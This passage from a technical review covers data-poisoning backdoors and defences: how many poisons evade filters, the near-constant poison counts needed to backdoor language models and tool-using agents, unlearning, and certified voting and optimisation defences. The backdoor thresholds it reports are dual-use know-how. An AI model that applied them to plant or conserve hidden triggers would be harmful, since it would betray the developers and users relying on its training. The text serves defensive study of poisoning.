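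### When 99% removal leaves dozens of poisons

A high removal rate can still leave many poisons if there were many to begin with. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi et al., 2023) studied a classifier of one-second spoken commands with 5,407 poisons in its training set. Removing 99% of them leaves 54. TraceGuard's average removal rate of 98.4% would leave about 87.

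Thebaud and colleagues knew which training examples were poisoned, so they could leave chosen numbers of them in the data and measure the effect. A few dozen were enough to raise attack success sharply, while accuracy stayed at about 94.7%. With 54 left, attack success had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points over ten trials, so it also depended on which poisons remained or on randomness in training.

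In the main attack, poison made up only 6% of the training set but about 60% of the examples labelled "left". If a filter examined each label separately, most of the "left" examples would be poisoned, and no robust estimator can handle a poisoned majority. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poison and 43% of the clean data, but the attack's success rate stayed at 99.5%.

The paper's own defence groups similar recordings into clusters and deletes those whose label differs from the majority label in their cluster. One version deletes these recordings under every label, and another only under the label that looks most suspicious. The published removal rates imply the following numbers of remaining poisons.

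| Trigger and target label | Poisons left | Attack success, filtering all labels | Attack success, filtering one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clap, "left" | 15 | 0.25% | 5.2% |
| Clap, "on" | 11 | 7.6% | 36.0% |
| Whistle, "left" | 10 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Music, "left" | 75 | 20.8% | 31.6% |
| Bark, "left" | 132 | 22.1% | 25.3% |

The number of remaining poisons does not predict attack success well here. The attack's success rate was 36% with 11 poisons left in one case, but 22% to 25% with 132 left in another. In all five rows, the attack also worked better when the filter kept more clean data, the opposite of the effect Hayase and colleagues proposed.

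### Near-constant counts in language models

For language models, the number of poisons seems to matter much more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, using three random seeds for each combination of model size, training data and poison count. They measured how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

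The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. A backdoor that made GPT-3.5 change language needed between 50 and 90 poisons to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The equation they fitted to these results implies that the hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisons needed by only about five. They warn that other equations could fit equally well, so extrapolating to much larger datasets is risky.

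These results resemble the ridge example with a fixed penalty. The additional clean documents do not contain the trigger, so they don't directly teach the model to ignore it. The number of poisons needed depends on the training method. In one set of GPT-3.5 experiments, it went from 20 to 90 as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was reduced.

Two 2026 studies also found thresholds in the number of poisons, but at very different levels. *SilentCall* examined backdoors that make an AI agent secretly use a software tool. Over 161 training runs, no backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisons, even when they made up 49% of the data. The number of poisons predicted which attacks worked, but their share of the data did not. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, a narrower range than Souly and colleagues tested.

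*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found a much lower threshold when fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Attack success was barely measurable with 15 poisons, about 50% with 19 and above 90% with 23. Clean accuracy stayed almost constant.

| Model and planted behaviour | Too few poisons | Enough poisons |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million to 13 billion parameters, gibberish | 100 | 250 |
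| GPT-3.5, change of language | not stated | 50–90 for 80% success |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | below 15 | 23 for 90% success |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | not stated | 15 or fewer for 90% success |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, hidden tool use | below 750 | often about 1,000 for 90% success |

No single number of remaining poisons is safe for every model and behaviour. A sharp threshold also makes the removal rate misleading, because the backdoor's success depends on how many poisons remain. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing eight of 23 poisons (about 35%) would leave 15 and nearly disable the backdoor, if those 15 were typical. Removing 90% of 250 would leave 25, which might be enough for the backdoor to work almost every time.

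Attacks that need only a near-constant number of poisoned samples are especially hard for variance filters to stop. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the poison made up 0.00016% of the tokens. Suppose it made up the same share of a set of representations with a variance of 1 in every direction. A filter with a threshold of 11 would remove nothing until the poison's mean was about 2,500 standard deviations from the clean mean. With 5% poison, the distance would be 14.5. The filter's estimate of the mean would be accurate in either case.

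A backdoor that works at first may not last. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoors they planted. Training GPT-3.5 on at least 100 examples that discouraged the planted behaviour reduced attack success to below 30%, and similar training on Pythia brought it close to zero. They did not show that any of their backdoors survives the full safety training of a commercial model.

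### When the remaining poison had little effect

The original spectral-signatures experiments show that a few remaining poisons do not always plant a backdoor. In the worst removal result, 57 poisons were left, but attack success fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. A network trained without any poison gave the adversary's label to 1.2% of the same images. Tran and colleagues used 1,000 triggered test images, so the difference is eight images and could easily be due to chance.

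The other large groups of remaining poisons were also harmless. With 24 poisons left, attack success was 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for a clean network. With 14 left, the figures were 1.4% and 1.1%.

The attack that left 57 poisons was already the weakest of the ResNet attacks, which may be part of the explanation. Tran and colleagues counted a backdoor as successfully planted only if it worked on about 90% of triggered images, and this one fell short even with all 250 poisons present. The remaining 57 may have been too few for the network to learn the trigger.

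The poisons that a filter misses may also be less effective than average. Results from Hayase and colleagues support this. In the table below, the middle columns describe three-pixel attacks after SPECTRE had filtered 500 poisons, and the last column gives attack success with only 125 poisons added and no defence.

| Original and false label | Left from 500 poisons | Attack success after retraining | Attack success with 125 unfiltered poisons |
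|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, truck | 126 | 57.6% | 86.8% |
| Dog, cat | 100 | 14.6% | 53.3% |
| Frog, bird | 200 | 4.8% | 20.8% |
| Ship, frog | 72 | 0.6% | 91.8% |

For frogs labelled as birds, 200 poisons that survived the filter were much less effective than 125 unfiltered ones. This may be because SPECTRE removes the images whose representations respond most strongly to the trigger and leaves those from which the network learns least. The three-pixel design may also contribute, because the filter might remove most of the poisons that carry one pixel and leave those that carry another.

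This pattern is not guaranteed to hold. The 126 poisoned aeroplane images that the defence failed to remove still produced a backdoor that worked on more than half of the images containing the trigger. An adversary who knows the defence could also try to design poisons that both evade it and train the model to respond strongly to the trigger.

### Retraining when only some of the poison is known

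Corrective unlearning aims to repair a trained model after the developer has identified only some of the bad data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the total. They then deleted random fractions of the poison, from 10% to 100%, and retrained the network each time. Because the deletions were random, the remaining poisons had not been selected by a filter.

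Retraining did not improve accuracy on triggered images when less than 80% of the poison had been deleted. So a little over 100 randomly chosen poisons were enough to keep the backdoor working, which is consistent with the 63% success rate that Hayase and colleagues measured with 125 poisons. Goel and colleagues report similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the backdoor, since it rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points after retraining.

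Privacy researchers usually treat retraining without the data to be forgotten as the standard for judging other unlearning methods. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the point that this standard fails for poisoning, because unidentified poison may remain in the retained data. A developer who filters and retrains faces the same problem.

Goel and colleagues also tested incorrect labels without a trigger, swapping the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs. Retraining helped steadily more as they identified more of the bad data. The ridge example suggests that this is because correctly labelled cats and dogs remain in the training set and counteract the wrong labels, so each deletion shifts the balance. In the backdoor case, there are no clean examples to counteract the trigger.

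One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did remove the backdoor with only 10% of the poisons identified. It compares how much each of the network's weights matters for the identified poisons and for the retained data, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately for the poisons. It works directly on the trained network, so it does not need to find the other 450 poisons.

The method's success suggests that this backdoor depended on a few weights, much as the ridge backdoor depends on one. Goel and colleagues found a few weights that were up to about 800 times as important for the poison as for the retained data. For the swapped labels, the largest ratio was below 200 and the method did not help. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels.

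## Can a bound on remaining poison become a guarantee about triggered inputs?

A limit on the number of poisons left does not by itself limit the attack success rate, because a few can be enough to plant a backdoor. The defender also has to control how the model learns from the kept data. One way is to train the model to resist every trigger the adversary might use. Another is to train many models on separate parts of the data, so that each remaining poison affects only one model, and combine their predictions by voting.

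### Which learning problems allow a backdoor

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study binary classification where the learner chooses from a class of classifiers that includes the true rule. The adversary picks a patch, which is a change to an input that preserves its true label, such as adding a trigger. The adversary applies the patch to examples of one label, relabels them with the other, and adds them to the training set. The learner then chooses a classifier with the fewest training mistakes.

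Whether an adversary can plant a backdoor depends on the problem's memorization capacity. This is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way, with one label per set, while still agreeing with the true rule on clean inputs with probability 1. If the class can memorize even one set of patched inputs, the adversary can plant a backdoor, and the number of poisons needed does not depend on the amount of clean data. If it can memorize none, no attack meets Manoj and Blum's definition of success.

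Linear classifiers allow backdoors when the clean data leave some directions unused. If the inputs have d coordinates but the clean inputs lie in an s-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least d − s. The trigger feature in the ridge regression example was one of these unused directions.

Backdoors are impossible for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin if the clean inputs fill a convex region, with positive probability in every small ball inside it. A classifier that disagrees with the true rule at one input then disagrees throughout a small region around it. Clean inputs sometimes fall in that region, so the classifier cannot agree with the true rule on clean inputs with probability 1.

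Manoj and Blum count an attack as successful only if it works for every number of clean examples, so an attack could still succeed on one dataset of fixed size even when the capacity is zero. Filling the input space with clean data also doesn't always bring the capacity to zero. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, a classifier that can switch labels two more times than the true rule can change its answer at a single point, which has probability zero.

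### Filtering and learning to resist triggers

Manoj and Blum also prove that filtering out backdoors is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists them. They measure resistance by the robust loss, the share of examples for which at least one allowed patch makes the classifier give the wrong label. Their two theorems share these assumptions:

- The clean examples are independent draws, a rule in the class labels them all correctly, and each label has a probability of at least 1/50.
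- The learner knows the full set of patches the adversary may use, and none of them changes the true label of a clean input, except with probability zero.
- The robust loss has a finite VC dimension V, a measure of how complex a set of rules is. The number of clean examples is at least of order (V + log(1/δ))/κ², where κ is the target robust loss, at most 1/10, and δ is the failure probability.
- The learner can minimise the robust loss on a finite dataset. The equivalence extends to efficient algorithms only if this step is efficient.

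The first theorem assumes that poison makes up at most a third of the training set. Suppose a filter returns a subset that keeps at least a fraction 1 − κ of the clean examples, and some classifier has a robust loss of order κ on that subset. Then a learner can use the filter to find a classifier with a robust loss of order κ on new inputs.

The running example, treated as a two-label problem, shows why. Suppose the filter discards at most 1% of the 4,750 clean images, and a classifier has a robust loss of at most 1% on the images that are kept. The classifier then fails on at most 50 kept images, and at most 47 clean images are missing. So however many poisons remain, a patch can fool it on at most 97 clean training images, or about 2%. With enough data, the figure for new images is similar.

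The second theorem proves the reverse direction when the poison share α is at most 1/6. If a learner reaches a robust loss of κ even when a share 2α of its data is poison, then some filter can return a subset on which minimising the robust loss gives a classifier that resists triggers on new inputs. The filter succeeds with probability at least 1 − 7δ. Manoj and Blum attribute the gap between α and 2α to their analysis.

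They conclude that a defence must be able to identify the poison, at least indirectly. But their definition of filtering requires only a subset on which robust training succeeds, and that subset may contain poison. A variance filter does not guarantee such a subset, and ordinary training on the kept images does not minimise the robust loss.

Much of the protection comes from the robust training. It tests every patch from a list on the clean images, so if the real trigger is on the list, the clean data counteract the poison. In the ridge example, adding the trigger to 5,000 correctly labelled aeroplanes would cut the effect of ten poisons from 91% of the adversary's shift to 0.2%. However, the list may not include a patch as large as a pasted hat.

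### Voting over separate parts

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee that requires no assumption about the clean data. The method divides the training set into k parts, trains one model on each, and returns the label with the most votes. It assigns each example to a part using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example into a number, so adding or deleting one example never moves another to a different part. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash.

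Each added or deleted example changes one part, and so at most one vote. If that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. With n₁ votes for the leader and n₂ for the runner-up, the prediction survives any

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

additions and deletions, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. (With several labels, the runner-up is the one with the largest n₂ + t.) The number ρ is the certified radius. Replacing an image counts as two changes, because the old and new images may belong to different parts. The proof also requires each part to produce the same model every time, so Levine and Feizi fixed the random seeds and sorted the examples before training.

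The guarantee holds whether the radius is measured from the clean dataset or the poisoned one. A defender has only the poisoned dataset, but can count the votes of the models trained on it. If the clean dataset is within ρ changes of the poisoned one, a vote of models trained on the clean data would give the same answer.

This also holds for an input with a trigger, but the certificate compares two training sets, not two inputs. If models trained on clean data would already mistake the triggered aeroplane for a bird, the certificate guarantees that same wrong prediction. To extend the protection to backdoors, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore assumes that the trigger does not work without poisoned training data.

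The argument also needs a limit on how many parts one change can affect, because one altered item in a graph, for example, might affect several. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) generalises the method to such data and describes how to divide a graph so that each connection or label is in exactly one part.

### Adding a filter before the vote

A defender could filter the data first and divide what is left. The certificate must then cover the symmetric difference between the kept set and the clean set, which includes both remaining poisons and missing clean images.

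Knowing that the adversary added 250 images is not enough to bound the difference, because a single poisoned image can change which clean images the filter deletes. As a result, 250 changes to the filter's input may cause more than 250 changes to its output. When the adversary only adds images, filtering reduces the difference only if it deletes more poisoned images than clean ones.

The worst-case theorems do not guarantee this. With the randomised filter, the difference may not fall, and if it starts at 250, the theorem allows up to a 1/3 chance that it reaches 750. A defender relying on that theorem would need a much larger vote margin after filtering than before. The basic filter for Gaussian data deletes mostly poison, but it may stop without deleting anything.

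The earlier limits on remaining poison also limit the difference if we assume that the clean and poisoned means are well separated, with a squared distance of at least 120 times the variance, as in the spectral signatures example. A filter that deletes b images and leaves m of the 250 poisons has deleted b − 250 + m clean images. Adding the m remaining poisons gives a difference of b − 250 + 2m.

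| Images deleted | Most poison left | Most clean images lost | Largest difference | Difference if no poison is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 | not possible |
| 250 | 89 | 89 | 178 | 0 |
| 375 | 23 | 148 | 171 | 125 |
| 500 | 11 | 261 | 272 | 250 |

Deleting 500 images leaves the fewest poisons but gives the weakest certificate, because deleting a clean image weakens the certificate as much as leaving a poison in.

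Suppose the defender deletes 375 images and trains 1,000 models on separate parts of the rest. On an aeroplane with the trigger, 700 models vote "aeroplane" and 300 vote "bird". With ties going to "aeroplane", the radius is 200. The kept set is at most 171 changes from the clean set, so models trained on the clean data would also answer "aeroplane". Without the filter, the same votes would give a radius too small to cover the 250 added poisons.

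This example leaves out the other nine labels. A defender who doesn't know the target label also deletes 375 images under each of them, which adds 3,375 missing clean images to the difference and makes the certificate useless. The defender can avoid this if the representations come from a fixed network trained on trusted data and the adversary poisoned only one label. In that case, the filter deletes the same images under the other nine labels with or without the attack, so the defender can compare the result with models trained on all the clean bird images and the filtered images under the other labels. The difference is again at most 171.

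The vote in the example is also unrealistic for CIFAR-10. When Levine and Feizi divided its 50,000 training images into 1,000 parts, a single model was right only 23.2% of the time, and the whole ensemble 44.5%. With 50 parts, the ensemble reached 70.2%, but its radius cannot exceed 25. A filter that deleted 375 images, including all 250 poisons, would still leave a difference of 125 because it would have deleted 125 clean images. The median radius in the 50-part experiment was 9, so to stay within it the filter could make at most nine errors, such as missing five poisons and deleting four clean birds.

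Certificates for handwritten digits allow more changes. Levine and Feizi split MNIST's 60,000 training digits into 1,200 parts and certified half of the test images against 448 changes. That would cover 250 added poisons without a filter. If the adversary added 600 and a filter deleted 500 of them along with 200 clean digits, the filtered set would differ from the clean set by 300 digits, which is within the certified radius of a typical image.

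### Certificates that include the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't count votes on triggered images in advance. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead certifies an ordinary image against both changes to the training data and a small trigger at once. One version combines Levine and Feizi's method with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, which the defender adds to many copies of the test image.

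With two labels, let p be the share of votes for the leading label over all models and noisy copies. Let q be the number of changed training examples divided by the number of models. The prediction survives any trigger of length ℓ for which

(1 − q)·Φ(Φ⁻¹((p − q)/(1 − q)) − ℓ/σ) > 1/2,

where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function and length means the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. With 1,000 models and p = 0.95, the largest trigger is 1.64σ if there is no poison. With 250 changes it falls to 1.07σ, and with the 171 left after filtering it is 1.29σ.

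Even a trigger that looks small may be too large for this. Changing one pixel from black to white alters three colour values by 1 each, a change of length 1.73. To certify against it with 171 changes, σ would have to be 1.34, which is more than the full range of a colour value and enough noise to hide the aeroplane as well as the trigger.

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each model on a random sample of the data, with noise added to the images. If 2% of the training set is poison, a sample of 50 contains one poisoned image on average, so the noise has to mask much less poison than if every model were trained on the full set. They tested the method on the digits 1 and 7, and let the adversary make a change of length up to 1 to each poisoned image and to the test image. At 2% poison, certified accuracy stayed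 above 45%, while an earlier method that added noise without sampling had already fallen to a trivial level at 0.5%.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's prediction is correct and the attack provably cannot change it. A classifier that always answered "1" would score about 50% on this task at any level of poison, so a score just above 45% is a weak guarantee in absolute terms. The method also takes a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the digit experiments and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

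### Exact certificates for very small models

Voting certificates assume that one changed example can completely control a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the worst possible attack on a single, ordinarily trained model. They write the whole training run as one optimisation problem. Its variables include the altered examples, the model's weights after every training step, and yes-or-no variables that mark which examples the adversary changed. The constraints reproduce each gradient step, and the objective is the damage, such as the number of test mistakes.

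A solver computes a lower and an upper bound on the worst damage an attack can do. Any solution it finds is a working attack, so the damage from that attack is a lower bound. Relaxing the constraints gives the upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, the certificate is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper bound is still valid.

The experiments used a single linear layer, with 80 to 320 training examples and at most ten input features. On 100 synthetic points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the adversary changed at most five labels. Earlier methods that use only relaxations, including *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), certified 0% accuracy in all these settings. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to their datasets, which were smaller than those in the earlier work.

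They describe how to extend the certificate to backdoors by letting the adversary alter test inputs as well, but they did not test this extension. The certificate also assumes that training has a fixed starting point and a fixed order of examples, and that each poisoned example replaces a clean one. A filter that deletes examples changes the batches, so, unlike voting, the method as formulated cannot simply be applied after a filter.

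### Are the certified radii too small to matter?

The main objection to voting certificates is that they cover far fewer changes to the training set than real attacks make. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against nine additions or deletions, or 0.018% of the training set, while a one-pixel backdoor worked a third of the time with 62 poisons. Accuracy also dropped sharply, with the ensemble getting 70% of ordinary test images right, compared with about 93% for a network that Tran and colleagues trained on all the clean data.

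More parts allow a larger radius but leave each model with less data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisons, whatever the defence. If this is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible.

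Trusted features make that easier. Levine and Feizi tested a version in which the adversary can change only labels, so every model can use features learned from all the unlabelled images. With 1,000 parts, the accuracy of a single CIFAR-10 model rose from 23.2% to 75.8%, and the median radius reached 392 label changes. A network trained on other, trustworthy images might help similarly when the adversary can add images, but these figures do not measure that.

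Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, improve the calculation by working out how many labels the adversary must change to flip each model's vote. With one type of model on CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts gave a median radius of 219 label changes, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. The ordinary vote count could never certify more than five changes with ten models. The result holds exactly only for infinitely wide networks, and the median covers only correctly classified images, whereas Levine and Feizi's covers all test images.

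| Method | What the adversary may change | Data | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi, 50 parts | Add or delete images | CIFAR-10 | 9 changes (median) |
| Levine and Feizi, 3,000 parts | Add or delete images | MNIST | 509 changes (median) |
| Levine and Feizi, 1,000 parts | Labels only | CIFAR-10 | 392 labels (median) |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues, 10 parts | Labels only | CIFAR-10 | 219 labels (median) |
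| Rose and Oprea | Training and test images, each by a length of at most 1 | Digits 1 and 7 | Over 45% certified accuracy at 2% poison |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Labels only | 100 synthetic points | Exact for up to 5 labels |

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single model trained on all of CIFAR-10, with no voting. Some of its predictions were certified to stay the same after up to 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the training set, while none from Levine and Feizi's ensembles were certified beyond 500. In Mohgaonkar and colleagues' tests, a single model had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same type, so dividing the data may itself reduce robustness when a defender can analyse the model directly. These certificates cover only changed labels, so they do not apply to the running example, in which the adversary adds altered images.
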